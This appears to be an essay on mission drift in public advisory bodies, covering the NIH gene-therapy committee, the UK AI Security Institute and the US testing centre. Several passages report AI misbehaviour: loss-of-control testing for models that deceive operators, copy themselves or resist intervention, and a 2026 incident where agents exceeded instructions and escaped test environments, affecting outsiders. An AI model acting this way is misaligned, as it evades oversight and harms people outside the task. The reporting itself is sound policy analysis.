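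NIH adopted the narrower criteria in 2016. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how a request for public review now began with a local board, which had to find an unknown risk, an untested laboratory model or a delivery method with poorly understood side effects. Only about 1 per cent of protocols then went to the committee. Gostin had chaired the Institute of Medicine's review, so he is well informed but hardly a neutral judge of its results. The low figure may overstate the drop in demand for public discussion. One person who later wrote to NIH suggested that the committee's members would have chosen more trials if the new rules had let them.

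In August 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending these reviews. BioPharma Dive described the plan as a return to the committee's "original function" of advising the NIH director on the scientific, safety and ethical issues of new biotechnologies. The 1974 charter was much narrower. It covered the hazards of recombinant DNA and did not mention ethics, but forty years of public debate had changed how people remembered the committee's purpose.

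The change took effect on 26 April 2019. Of the 43 comments NIH had received, a minority wanted to keep the existing system. Some warned that local boards lacked the expertise to manage alone, but NIH (2019) replied that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of gene therapy. Others argued that the NIH guidelines protected the committee's core functions better than a charter would. NIH answered that charters normally set out the duties of such committees, and it removed the duties from the guidelines.

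NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and gave it a new charter covering emerging biotechnologies. It met about twice a year to address subjects on which NIH asked for advice. Its reports covered gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), health data and public involvement in clinical research. Finch and Gostin discuss a criticism by the scholar Cargill that the committee never examined the transplantation of animal organs into people, although its members had raised the subject at their first meeting. Finch and Gostin partly blame the committee's structure and limited resources. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* puts its annual cost at about $208,000, plus staff time equal to less than one full-time employee.

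NIH told members in May 2025 that it was closing the committee, and they met for the last time on 29 September. Five days earlier, NIH had filed a renewed charter that would have run for two more years. The committee's work probably had little to do with the closure. The US health department disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year.

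### Adaptation or survival?

The committee's move into gene therapy can look like an organisation finding new work in order to survive, much as Sills expected of the polio foundation. Its original job was shrinking when the new one appeared. Walters and colleagues also write that its offer to review trials prevented the creation of a new regulatory agency, which several congressional leaders wanted. NIH had a reason to welcome the role, since a new agency could have taken control of research NIH funded.

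But the idea came from a presidential commission, after religious leaders had asked for oversight and Cline had shown what a determined researcher might do without it. In 1995 the committee also exempted routine trials from its own review, and a year later nearly half of the members who commented on its approval role were willing to lose it. A body chiefly concerned with survival would have kept both roles. No other federal body offered a public hearing on the ethics of a particular trial, and two years after the committee's reviews ended, Walters and colleagues found that nothing had replaced them. Walters had helped to build the system and his article calls for a new one, but the FDA's closed procedure supports this finding.

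Adaptation therefore better explains the committee's shift in the 1980s. Reputation matters more in explaining its survival in 1996, when people who valued its history persuaded NIH to keep it after the FDA had taken over much of its work. That support was not enough to preserve protocol review in 2019, after more than two decades of trials had made gene therapy seem less exceptional.

Very little of this history counts as drift, because the NIH director could change the committee's duties, and directors ordered both the start and end of gene therapy review. The clearest drift was in how others used the committee. Outsiders treated its safety approval as a scientific endorsement, and after 1997 local boards often relied on advice they did not have to follow. Walters and colleagues think the committee had in many ways become a public advisory committee for the FDA, although its stated purpose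 in NIH's 2005 *Charter Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* was still to advise the NIH director.

### The five questions

| Question | Taking on gene therapy, 1983–1985 | Giving up protocol review, 1995–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Advise on the hazards of recombinant DNA, ways to contain it and rules for researchers | The same text, though by 2005 the charter covered recombinant DNA research in general |
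| What did it later do? | Prepared to review the science and ethics of trials in patients, in public | Discussed a falling share of trials, then none |
| Which audience wanted the change? | Religious leaders, the presidential commission and some members of Congress | Gene therapy companies and researchers, while patient groups and ethicists mostly resisted in 1996 |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | Yes: the NIH director, in April 1984 | Yes: NIH, in 1996–97, 2016 and 2019 |
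| Which rival explanation fits? | A change in the technology, which had made gene transfer into patients possible | Overlap with the FDA, and growing experience with the treatments |

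## The UK AI Security Institute: a research body expected to act as an inspector

After 1997 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could no longer approve or block a trial, yet local boards still relied on its advice. The UK AI Security Institute has been in a similar position from the start. It is a research organisation inside the British government that tests frontier models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop them releasing a model. Even so, ministers, MPs and journalists increasingly talk about it as if its job were to make sure powerful AI is safe.

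### The 2023 charter

The institute has no founding statute. Its charter is a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented it to Parliament that November. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and humanity from rapid or unforeseen advances in AI.

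The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce had also looked for ways to use AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities, but the department kept those jobs. The institute had three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its early tests were to cover four areas.

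- Misuse: whether a model could help people with cyber-crime, biological or chemical weapons, or large disinformation campaigns.
- Effects on society: among them psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- Safeguards: how well a model's protections withstand people who try to break them.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

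The paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. Its tests would not aim to designate any system as safe, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers gave a scientific reason for this caution: testing might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to prove that its safeguards worked. They expected the results to help governments and companies make better decisions and to provide "an early warning system" for some of the most serious risks.

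The institute depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and the government said it would "seek" the same for the institute. Its funding was more certain. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed that much.

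The paper left the choice of research subjects fairly open. The institute would perform the three functions "initially", and its areas of testing were "likely to expand". A new research topic is therefore hard to classify as drift, but deciding which models companies may release would clearly depart from the charter.

### A new name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Donelan's successor Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and said that its work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He did not repeat that assurance in the letter, and he described at least three changes.

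The institute would no longer focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. He had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether open or closed. He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on threats such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle wrote that the new name "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". Few ministers justify a change to a public body so openly by public expectations. But he cited no survey or complaint, and he did not say which part of the public he meant. He also gave the technical reason that AI systems had become clearly better at tasks relevant to national security over the previous 18 months. A reader cannot tell from the letter which reason mattered more. If reputation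 was behind the change, it was a minister who acted on it, and the gain was uncertain. In Alon-Barkat and Gilad's experiment, it was familiar symbols that improved opinions, and the old name was only 15 months old.

The change of name also changed what "security" meant. In the 2023 founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack or theft, and "AI safety" meant preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The risks Kyle put first, chemical weapons and AI-assisted cyber-attacks, therefore came under safety in that paper. He used "security" in the everyday sense of protecting the country, so much of what sounded like a new direction was work the institute was already doing.

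Freedom of speech is a stranger case because the 2023 paper never mentioned it. The closest topics were disinformation and trust in institutions. The paper did mention bias several times. The institute was to test models for biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", and might develop ways to search training data for bias, but Kyle removed bias from the charter.

### Did the work change?

| Subject | 2023 charter | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Work by 2026 |
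|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons | Included | Put first | Central to the research agenda |
| Crime | Mainly cyber-crime | New team | On the research agenda |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not among the listed priorities |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | A team on human influence |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept as a future risk | Tests of autonomy and self-replication |

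The AI Security Institute's current research agenda prioritises cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. These priorities closely match Kyle's letter. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, so the public list is an incomplete guide.

But the emphasis on national security was older than the new name. In evidence published by UK Parliament, an official told a Commons committee in November 2023 that by safety the government meant two concerns. One was that powerful capabilities might reach people who wished the country harm, and the other was the catastrophic risk of putting more and more social and economic processes under the control of AI. The first published results had a similar focus. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the tests it ran in April 2024 covered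 cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not effects on society.

*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, opens by recalling warnings of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and a rise in cyber-attacks. The institute still had its old name then. The renaming seems to have removed more from its charter than from its research.

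The institute has continued some of its work on AI's effects on society. In June 2026 its human influence team released RealityTest, which the institute describes as a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. It covers speech and text in five languages. Staff also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. The 2023 paper covered both persuasion and manipulation, neither of which fits easily under weapons or crime.

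The institute has also continued to study loss of control, though its new name might suggest otherwise. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country must not ignore this. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute assesses whether models can do simplified versions of AI research and whether they can copy themselves to other computers.

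Staff numbers and funding are weaker evidence of the direction of the institute's work. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now reports a technical staff of over 100. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. That sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier AI, and the announcement does not break it down. The institute has grown, and nothing in these figures suggests that growth in one area came from cuts in another, but they do not separate spending on misuse from spending on loss of control.

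The institute followed Kyle's instruction to test open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The founding paper had already put open systems in scope, so Kyle's instruction made them a higher priority but did not expand the institute's scope.

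On balance, Kyle's assurance was accurate for most of the testing but not for bias and crime. Ministers could reasonably reply that other government work addressed bias. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and his department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products work as they should. But he described these as helping organisations adopt AI fairly and safely. They do not obviously replace the government testing of frontier models for discrimination before release that the 2023 paper had promised.

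### The criticism of a turn to defence

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the change as soon as Kyle announced it. It focused on the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, which it took as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. It also argued that frontier AI systems could endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

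Kyle's letter gives the partnership a narrower purpose, to assess whether the scientific abilities of advanced AI could also be used to cause harm. The founding paper had already provided for help from "the defence and national security community". Testing whether a model can help design a weapon is different from building military AI, and the published work so far is testing. AI Now's concern is more persuasive as a warning about whom the institute hears from. A body that works mainly with defence and police officials will probably hear less from people whom biased systems treat unfairly, and may in time see their problems as someone else's responsibility.

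The mission statement has also changed, though this attracted less notice. The institute now aims to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This puts governments first, whereas the 2023 statement included humanity among the intended beneficiaries. The institute still publishes a good deal, but the new wording would justify publishing less.

### How an evaluation differs from an inspection

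In a pre-deployment evaluation, a company agrees to share an unreleased model, and the institute's staff give it tasks. In chemistry and biology, for example, they compare the model's laboratory instructions with those of experts with doctorates. Some autonomy tasks test skills that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Other staff try to defeat the model's safeguards. The institute gives its findings to the company, which can then strengthen the safeguards, and the company decides when to release the model.

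Unlike the FDA, the institute cannot demand a product for review, set a pass mark or delay a launch. Its influence depends on whether a company is willing to listen, and on how the company would look if it ignored a warning. Companies do seem to listen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

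Official descriptions make the arrangement sound firmer than it is. A UK government factsheet lists "independent testing of leading AI systems, before and after deployment" among the government's main responses to AI risk. In a government announcement when the trends report appeared, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of working with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", but a developer could decline to fix them. The institute's own website includes "working with AI developers to ensure responsible development" among its tasks, although a voluntary tester can only encourage it.

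### How Parliament and ministers came to rely on it

Members of both Houses asked about stronger powers for the institute soon after it was renamed. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a question from March 2025 on whether the institute should receive regulatory powers, including enforcement. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government meant to bring forward legislation on the most powerful systems. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records another question, from July, on whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. This time Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI, and she did not mention legislation for frontier models. In October a peer asked about "binding regulatory functions", and the reply recorded by Parallel Parliament also favoured existing regulators.

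These questions show a demand for an inspector well before the events of 2026, and that ministers knew of it and did not meet it.

The institute's profile rose sharply in April 2026, when it evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 15 April, two ministers warned British companies in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed rare expertise. The government's announcement, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (WiredGov, 2026), cited the institute's finding of substantially greater capability in models such as Mythos. This was the early-warning role that the charter had described, and the institute's technical result became advice to company directors within days.

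Ministers then began to cite the institute's access as an achievement in itself. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance. It also records that Narayan, asked in the Commons how the government was helping to ensure responsible development, named the institute first. In another Lords debate it covers, a peer wanted the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. The minister replied that the government took the institute's research "very seriously" as advice, and that most AI should be regulated where people use it.

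In September, researchers warned of catastrophe and the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported a Cabinet Office spokesperson's reply that Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". In each of these exchanges, someone asked what would restrain AI companies, and the government pointed to a research body that has no power to restrain them. No minister claimed that the institute had certified a model as safe, but by citing it in response to calls for control, they encouraged people to treat it as a form of control.

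### Standing and scrutiny in the summer of 2026

In a test the institute ran in July 2026, AI agents acted outside their instructions and affected people who had no part in the test. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted it among three major cases that year of agents escaping their test environments. This was awkward for a government tester, since one of the other cases involved OpenAI, whose models the institute examines. The institute's standing among specialists nevertheless held up well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judged it "highly effective" in November, and MPs praised its work the same month. The institute also continued testing, and in October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which staff had rerun the scenario to study the models' behaviour.

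On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. The chair also asked whether ministers were confident that developers' own tests before release were rigorous enough.

Three days later the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July for a meeting, heard nothing definite for almost two months, and then been given a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026) called the meeting "central" to the evidence his committee needed and wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He demanded an answer by 15 September and copied the letter to the AI minister.

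The committee's inquiry was about AI, business and the future of the workforce. Jobs were not on the 2023 list of areas for testing, though the paper's broad definition of safety included economic harm. The committee had come to see the institute as a general authority on AI, answerable to Parliament for what it knew. A research team, unlike a regulator, might think of a meeting with MPs as one request among many. Bertelli and Busuioc's fear that an admired agency escapes scrutiny is somewhat relevant, though here the committee noticed the delay and pressed its case.

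### Seventeen days without assured access

The institute's dependence on goodwill became public later that month. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

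According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The White House may have made its request privately before Politico reported it, which could explain both cases. If it did not, Anthropic had decided at least once on its own to bypass the institute. That would be more troubling for the institute, because a company's loss of interest would be harder to reverse than a government's request.

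On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without offending the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual gap in access may have been longer or shorter, and its effect depends on how many models the companies were about to release.

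In those weeks, a foreign government was able to suspend the activity for which the institute was best known, even though no one in London had changed its charter and its staff had not changed their work. That is a serious threat to an agency whose reputation rests on doing something no other body does. The situation somewhat resembles the TVA's dependence on the agricultural colleges, because a partner that supplies something essential gains influence without holding any office. There is no sign in the published work that companies have used this influence to soften the institute's findings. But if staff feared losing access, they might soften the findings without being asked, and such caution would leave few traces.

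Writing in the press on 23 October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. The question makes sense only if regulation has become part of the institute's purpose. As a source of knowledge about frontier models, it was doing what its founders had asked.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the renamed Business and Trade Committee with a wider remit, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised the institute's "invaluable work" and repeated that it was not a regulator. They warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. They listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to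 halt their deployment.

### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November the institute's two directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That afternoon the Prime Minister's Office released the letter, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) posted it on the institute's site as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

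The passages that became public through the hearing and the news agencies state as fact that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their assessment that safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The most widely reported sentence is a forecast, in which the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, possibly causing serious harm.

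The directors were equally careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build more capable AI without human involvement. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go and whether it would reach that point. Burnham then told the committee that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, these words follow the quotation and seem to be his own comment, but the news report attributes them to the institute's letter. His office went further in its announcement, referring to "a dangerous tipping point".

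By the time the story reached Denmark, it had lost most of the caution that a technical body attaches to its forecasts. The headline of Fischer-Nielsen (2026), *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, called the letter's senders the people who know most about AI safety in the world and said their warning was sending shivers down spines. A standfirst added that the people behind AI risked losing control. The institute's technical reputation gave the warning its force.

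Writing to the prime minister about AI that speeds up its own development was well within the charter and closely fit the aim of minimising surprise. The 2023 paper called for early warnings and said evaluators might track whether AI could help create more powerful systems and so cause rapid advances. It also provided for sharing findings with the public where appropriate.

It is harder to say whether the forecast fits the institute's role. Donelan had wanted the institute to move the debate from "the speculative and philosophical" towards "the scientific and empirical", and the forecast is a belief the directors hold with high uncertainty, not a test result. One could argue that a warning is of little use if it comes only after proof, and that the directors labelled their uncertainty clearly. In the quoted passages, they don't tell the government what to do or judge a named model or company,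 and in that respect they kept to their role as advisers more strictly than the people who quoted them.

Burnham decided to make the warning public. His office said he had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter arrived the day before a scheduled hearing, which suggests that officials had planned the two together. The institute was close to Downing Street. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when the trends report appeared. The directors gave their warning with political backing rather than over the heads of ministers, and Burnham used the letter to support his plans for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027.

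The letter also proves little about the institute's independence from the companies. Burnham said leading figures in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly urged governments to "pace the frontier" in September. It would be a much harder test if the institute published a warning about one company's model just before a launch, against that company's wishes.

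### A wider remit, and who should decide it

Burnham gave the institute more to do on the same day. It would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and offer independent evaluation to AI companies and expertise to other countries. The founders had already mentioned support for standards in testing, but drafting standards for governments to agree is closer to rule-making than studying how to test. Since the prime minister announced these tasks and the Budget funded testing, they are better described as change the government ordered than as drift.

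Some supporters want the institute to go further. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that its privileged access is no longer secure and that it should build on its other strengths. It could help British companies that test AI become trusted suppliers, partly by extending Inspect, its free evaluation software, which several other countries' institutes already use. It could help define the requirements that such companies must meet before a national body certifies them. It could also research how to verify claims about AI systems and trace the actions of AI agents.

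They acknowledge that work on the assurance industry would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". This may concede too much for parts of their plan, because the 2023 paper already promised to support the young assurance industry. But they are right about certification, which would give the institute some influence over which companies win public contracts. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, which is a practical objection to every proposal for new duties.

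ControlAI, a campaign group, would go much further and make the institute an independent regulator in a system where developers need licences to proceed. The Commons committee was more cautious. It wanted new legal powers, but thought that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. The institute would then supply evidence, as its founders intended, and someone else would act on it.

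The disagreement is partly about whether the institute could still learn as much if it became a regulator. Companies may tell a research partner things that they would hide from an enforcer, and the institute hires many of its staff from those companies. But the September episode showed that a partner can do little when cooperation stops. A legal right of access would be of limited help because, as the committee noted, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release its model elsewhere first, and the institute would lose the early access that makes its work valuable.

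There is a good case that most of the changes in the institute's work since 2023 were sensible adaptation. Models became much better at hacking, and the institute put more effort into testing for it. There is less evidence that the institute's reputation caused these changes. The only direct support is Kyle's appeal to public expectations, and he could also point to a rising threat. Reputation does more to explain why the institute came to be seen as an inspector. Parliament wanted someone to check the companies, ministers were unwilling to create a regulator, and an admired team of experts already had access to the models. The government's refusal to legislate mattered as much as the team's good name, because ministers with a real regulator would have had less reason to cite a research institute.

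### The five questions

| Question | Focus on security, from 2025 | Treatment as an inspector, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Test advanced AI for misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Inform governments and companies, without regulating, certifying or blocking models |
| What did it later do? | Stopped focusing on bias, added work on crime and continued most other testing | Much the same voluntary testing, which ministers cited when MPs and others asked for controls |
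| Which audience wanted the change? | The public, according to Kyle, though he offered no evidence | MPs, peers, campaigners and parts of the press |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | Yes: Kyle, in February 2025 | No: ministers gave it no powers, though Burnham ordered the letter's publication and the work on standards |
| Which rival explanation fits? | AI's growing ability to help with attacks | The lack of a regulator for frontier AI, and a series of alarming incidents |

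## The US centre for AI testing: three names and a changing place in government

The American counterpart of Britain's institute has had three names in three years, and it has lost influence within the government while its technical work continued. It is a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. Like the British institute, it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. No founding statute sets out its duties, so a commerce secretary can change them through a press release.

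### The three mission texts

President Biden's administration created the institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test for emerging risks and known harms.

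Donald Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute kept working. It narrowly escaped deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that a draft announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. A few weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, without the word "safety". In a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

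| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Develop standards and tests for safe AI | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Kept |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing and authentication of content | Voluntary standards and guidelines, mainly on security | Kept |
| Risks to test for | Emerging risks and known harms | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons | Kept |
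| Foreign models | No specific duty | Compare them with American ones and look for back doors and foreign influence | Kept |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | Kept |
| Word for the technology | AI | AI | Super intelligence (SI) |

Almost all the substantive changes came in 2025. Lutnick added the duties on foreign models and foreign regulation, dropped content authentication, and narrowed the risks to those that testers can demonstrate. He kept the voluntary tests, which still covered the dangers that most concerned national security officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy campaign group, saw enough continuity to welcome the change. In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its president, Brad Carson, praised the focus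 on security weaknesses and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The third text is nearly a copy of the second. The opening sentence in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one NIST (2025) used when it announced the previous name, with "SI" in place of "AI". The six duties below it follow Lutnick's statement almost word for word. The text still uses the future tense, stating that the office "will serve" as industry's contact, although the office has had this mission for more than a year.

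The new name came from an executive order that the White House unveiled on 29 September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's general page on AI dates from 2017, but staff edited it on 30 September and its title is now *Super intelligence* (2017). The National Science Foundation has made the same change on its site. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but kept the old one in legal language and historical records.

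The order only changed the word for AI in general, so the centre's new name does not mean that it has moved on to "superintelligence" as researchers normally use the term, for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. A draft guide on "SI-driven uplift", now open for comment, deals with the familiar subject of how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

The centre and its partners abroad have also dropped "safety" from the name of their network. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as NIST recorded at the time. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network still publishes advice on how to test AI, which is most of the useful work such institutes can do together.

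### What the centre tested

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, and that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly examined an unreleased model. The agreements continued after the change of president, and a Commerce spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that they were "ongoing", with updated terms.

Most of the centre's public work came from its duty to study foreign models. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In December 2025 it published NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The centre found that the model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It also found that the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time when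 testers asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

The centre's evaluations of Chinese models fit the 2025 text closely. They also appealed to politicians who cared little for "AI safety", since a report on the weaknesses of Chinese models is easy to defend in Washington. A Republican senator later praised these evaluations in particular when he argued that the centre should keep publishing.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker or no safeguards so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and a group of specialists from across government gave regular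 feedback.

The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, although the mission text gives the centre the lead only in "unclassified evaluations". This is a small departure, because the centre's mission also includes helping defence and intelligence agencies with their assessments. Still, the agreements show the centre's work moving towards classified testing a month before an executive order assigned much of that work to other agencies.

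### Two directors in three months

The centre's leadership was already unsettled when it signed those agreements. In April the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was gone after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official gave a less specific account, thanking Burns, who was still going through the hiring process, and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction.

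The Post's version is plausible because the administration's relations with Anthropic were very bad. Earlier that year the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A career at a leading AI company would normally help a director's standing with engineers, but a career at Anthropic was a liability with the president's staff.

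Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official then said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as "the next Director". Arvind Raman became acting head of the centre while remaining director of NIST, The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reported. Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still open in mid-August.

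### The June order and the pause in publishing

In April Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, the model whose hacking ability led British ministers to write to company directors. Trump responded on 2 June with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asked companies to let the government see frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, but did not require it. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) linked the order to alarm over the software weaknesses that models like Mythos had revealed.

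The order put three officials in charge of a new classified process for measuring how well models could hack: the Treasury secretary, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought this gave a new group the work the centre was already doing.

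On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The centre could continue testing and share its results inside the government.

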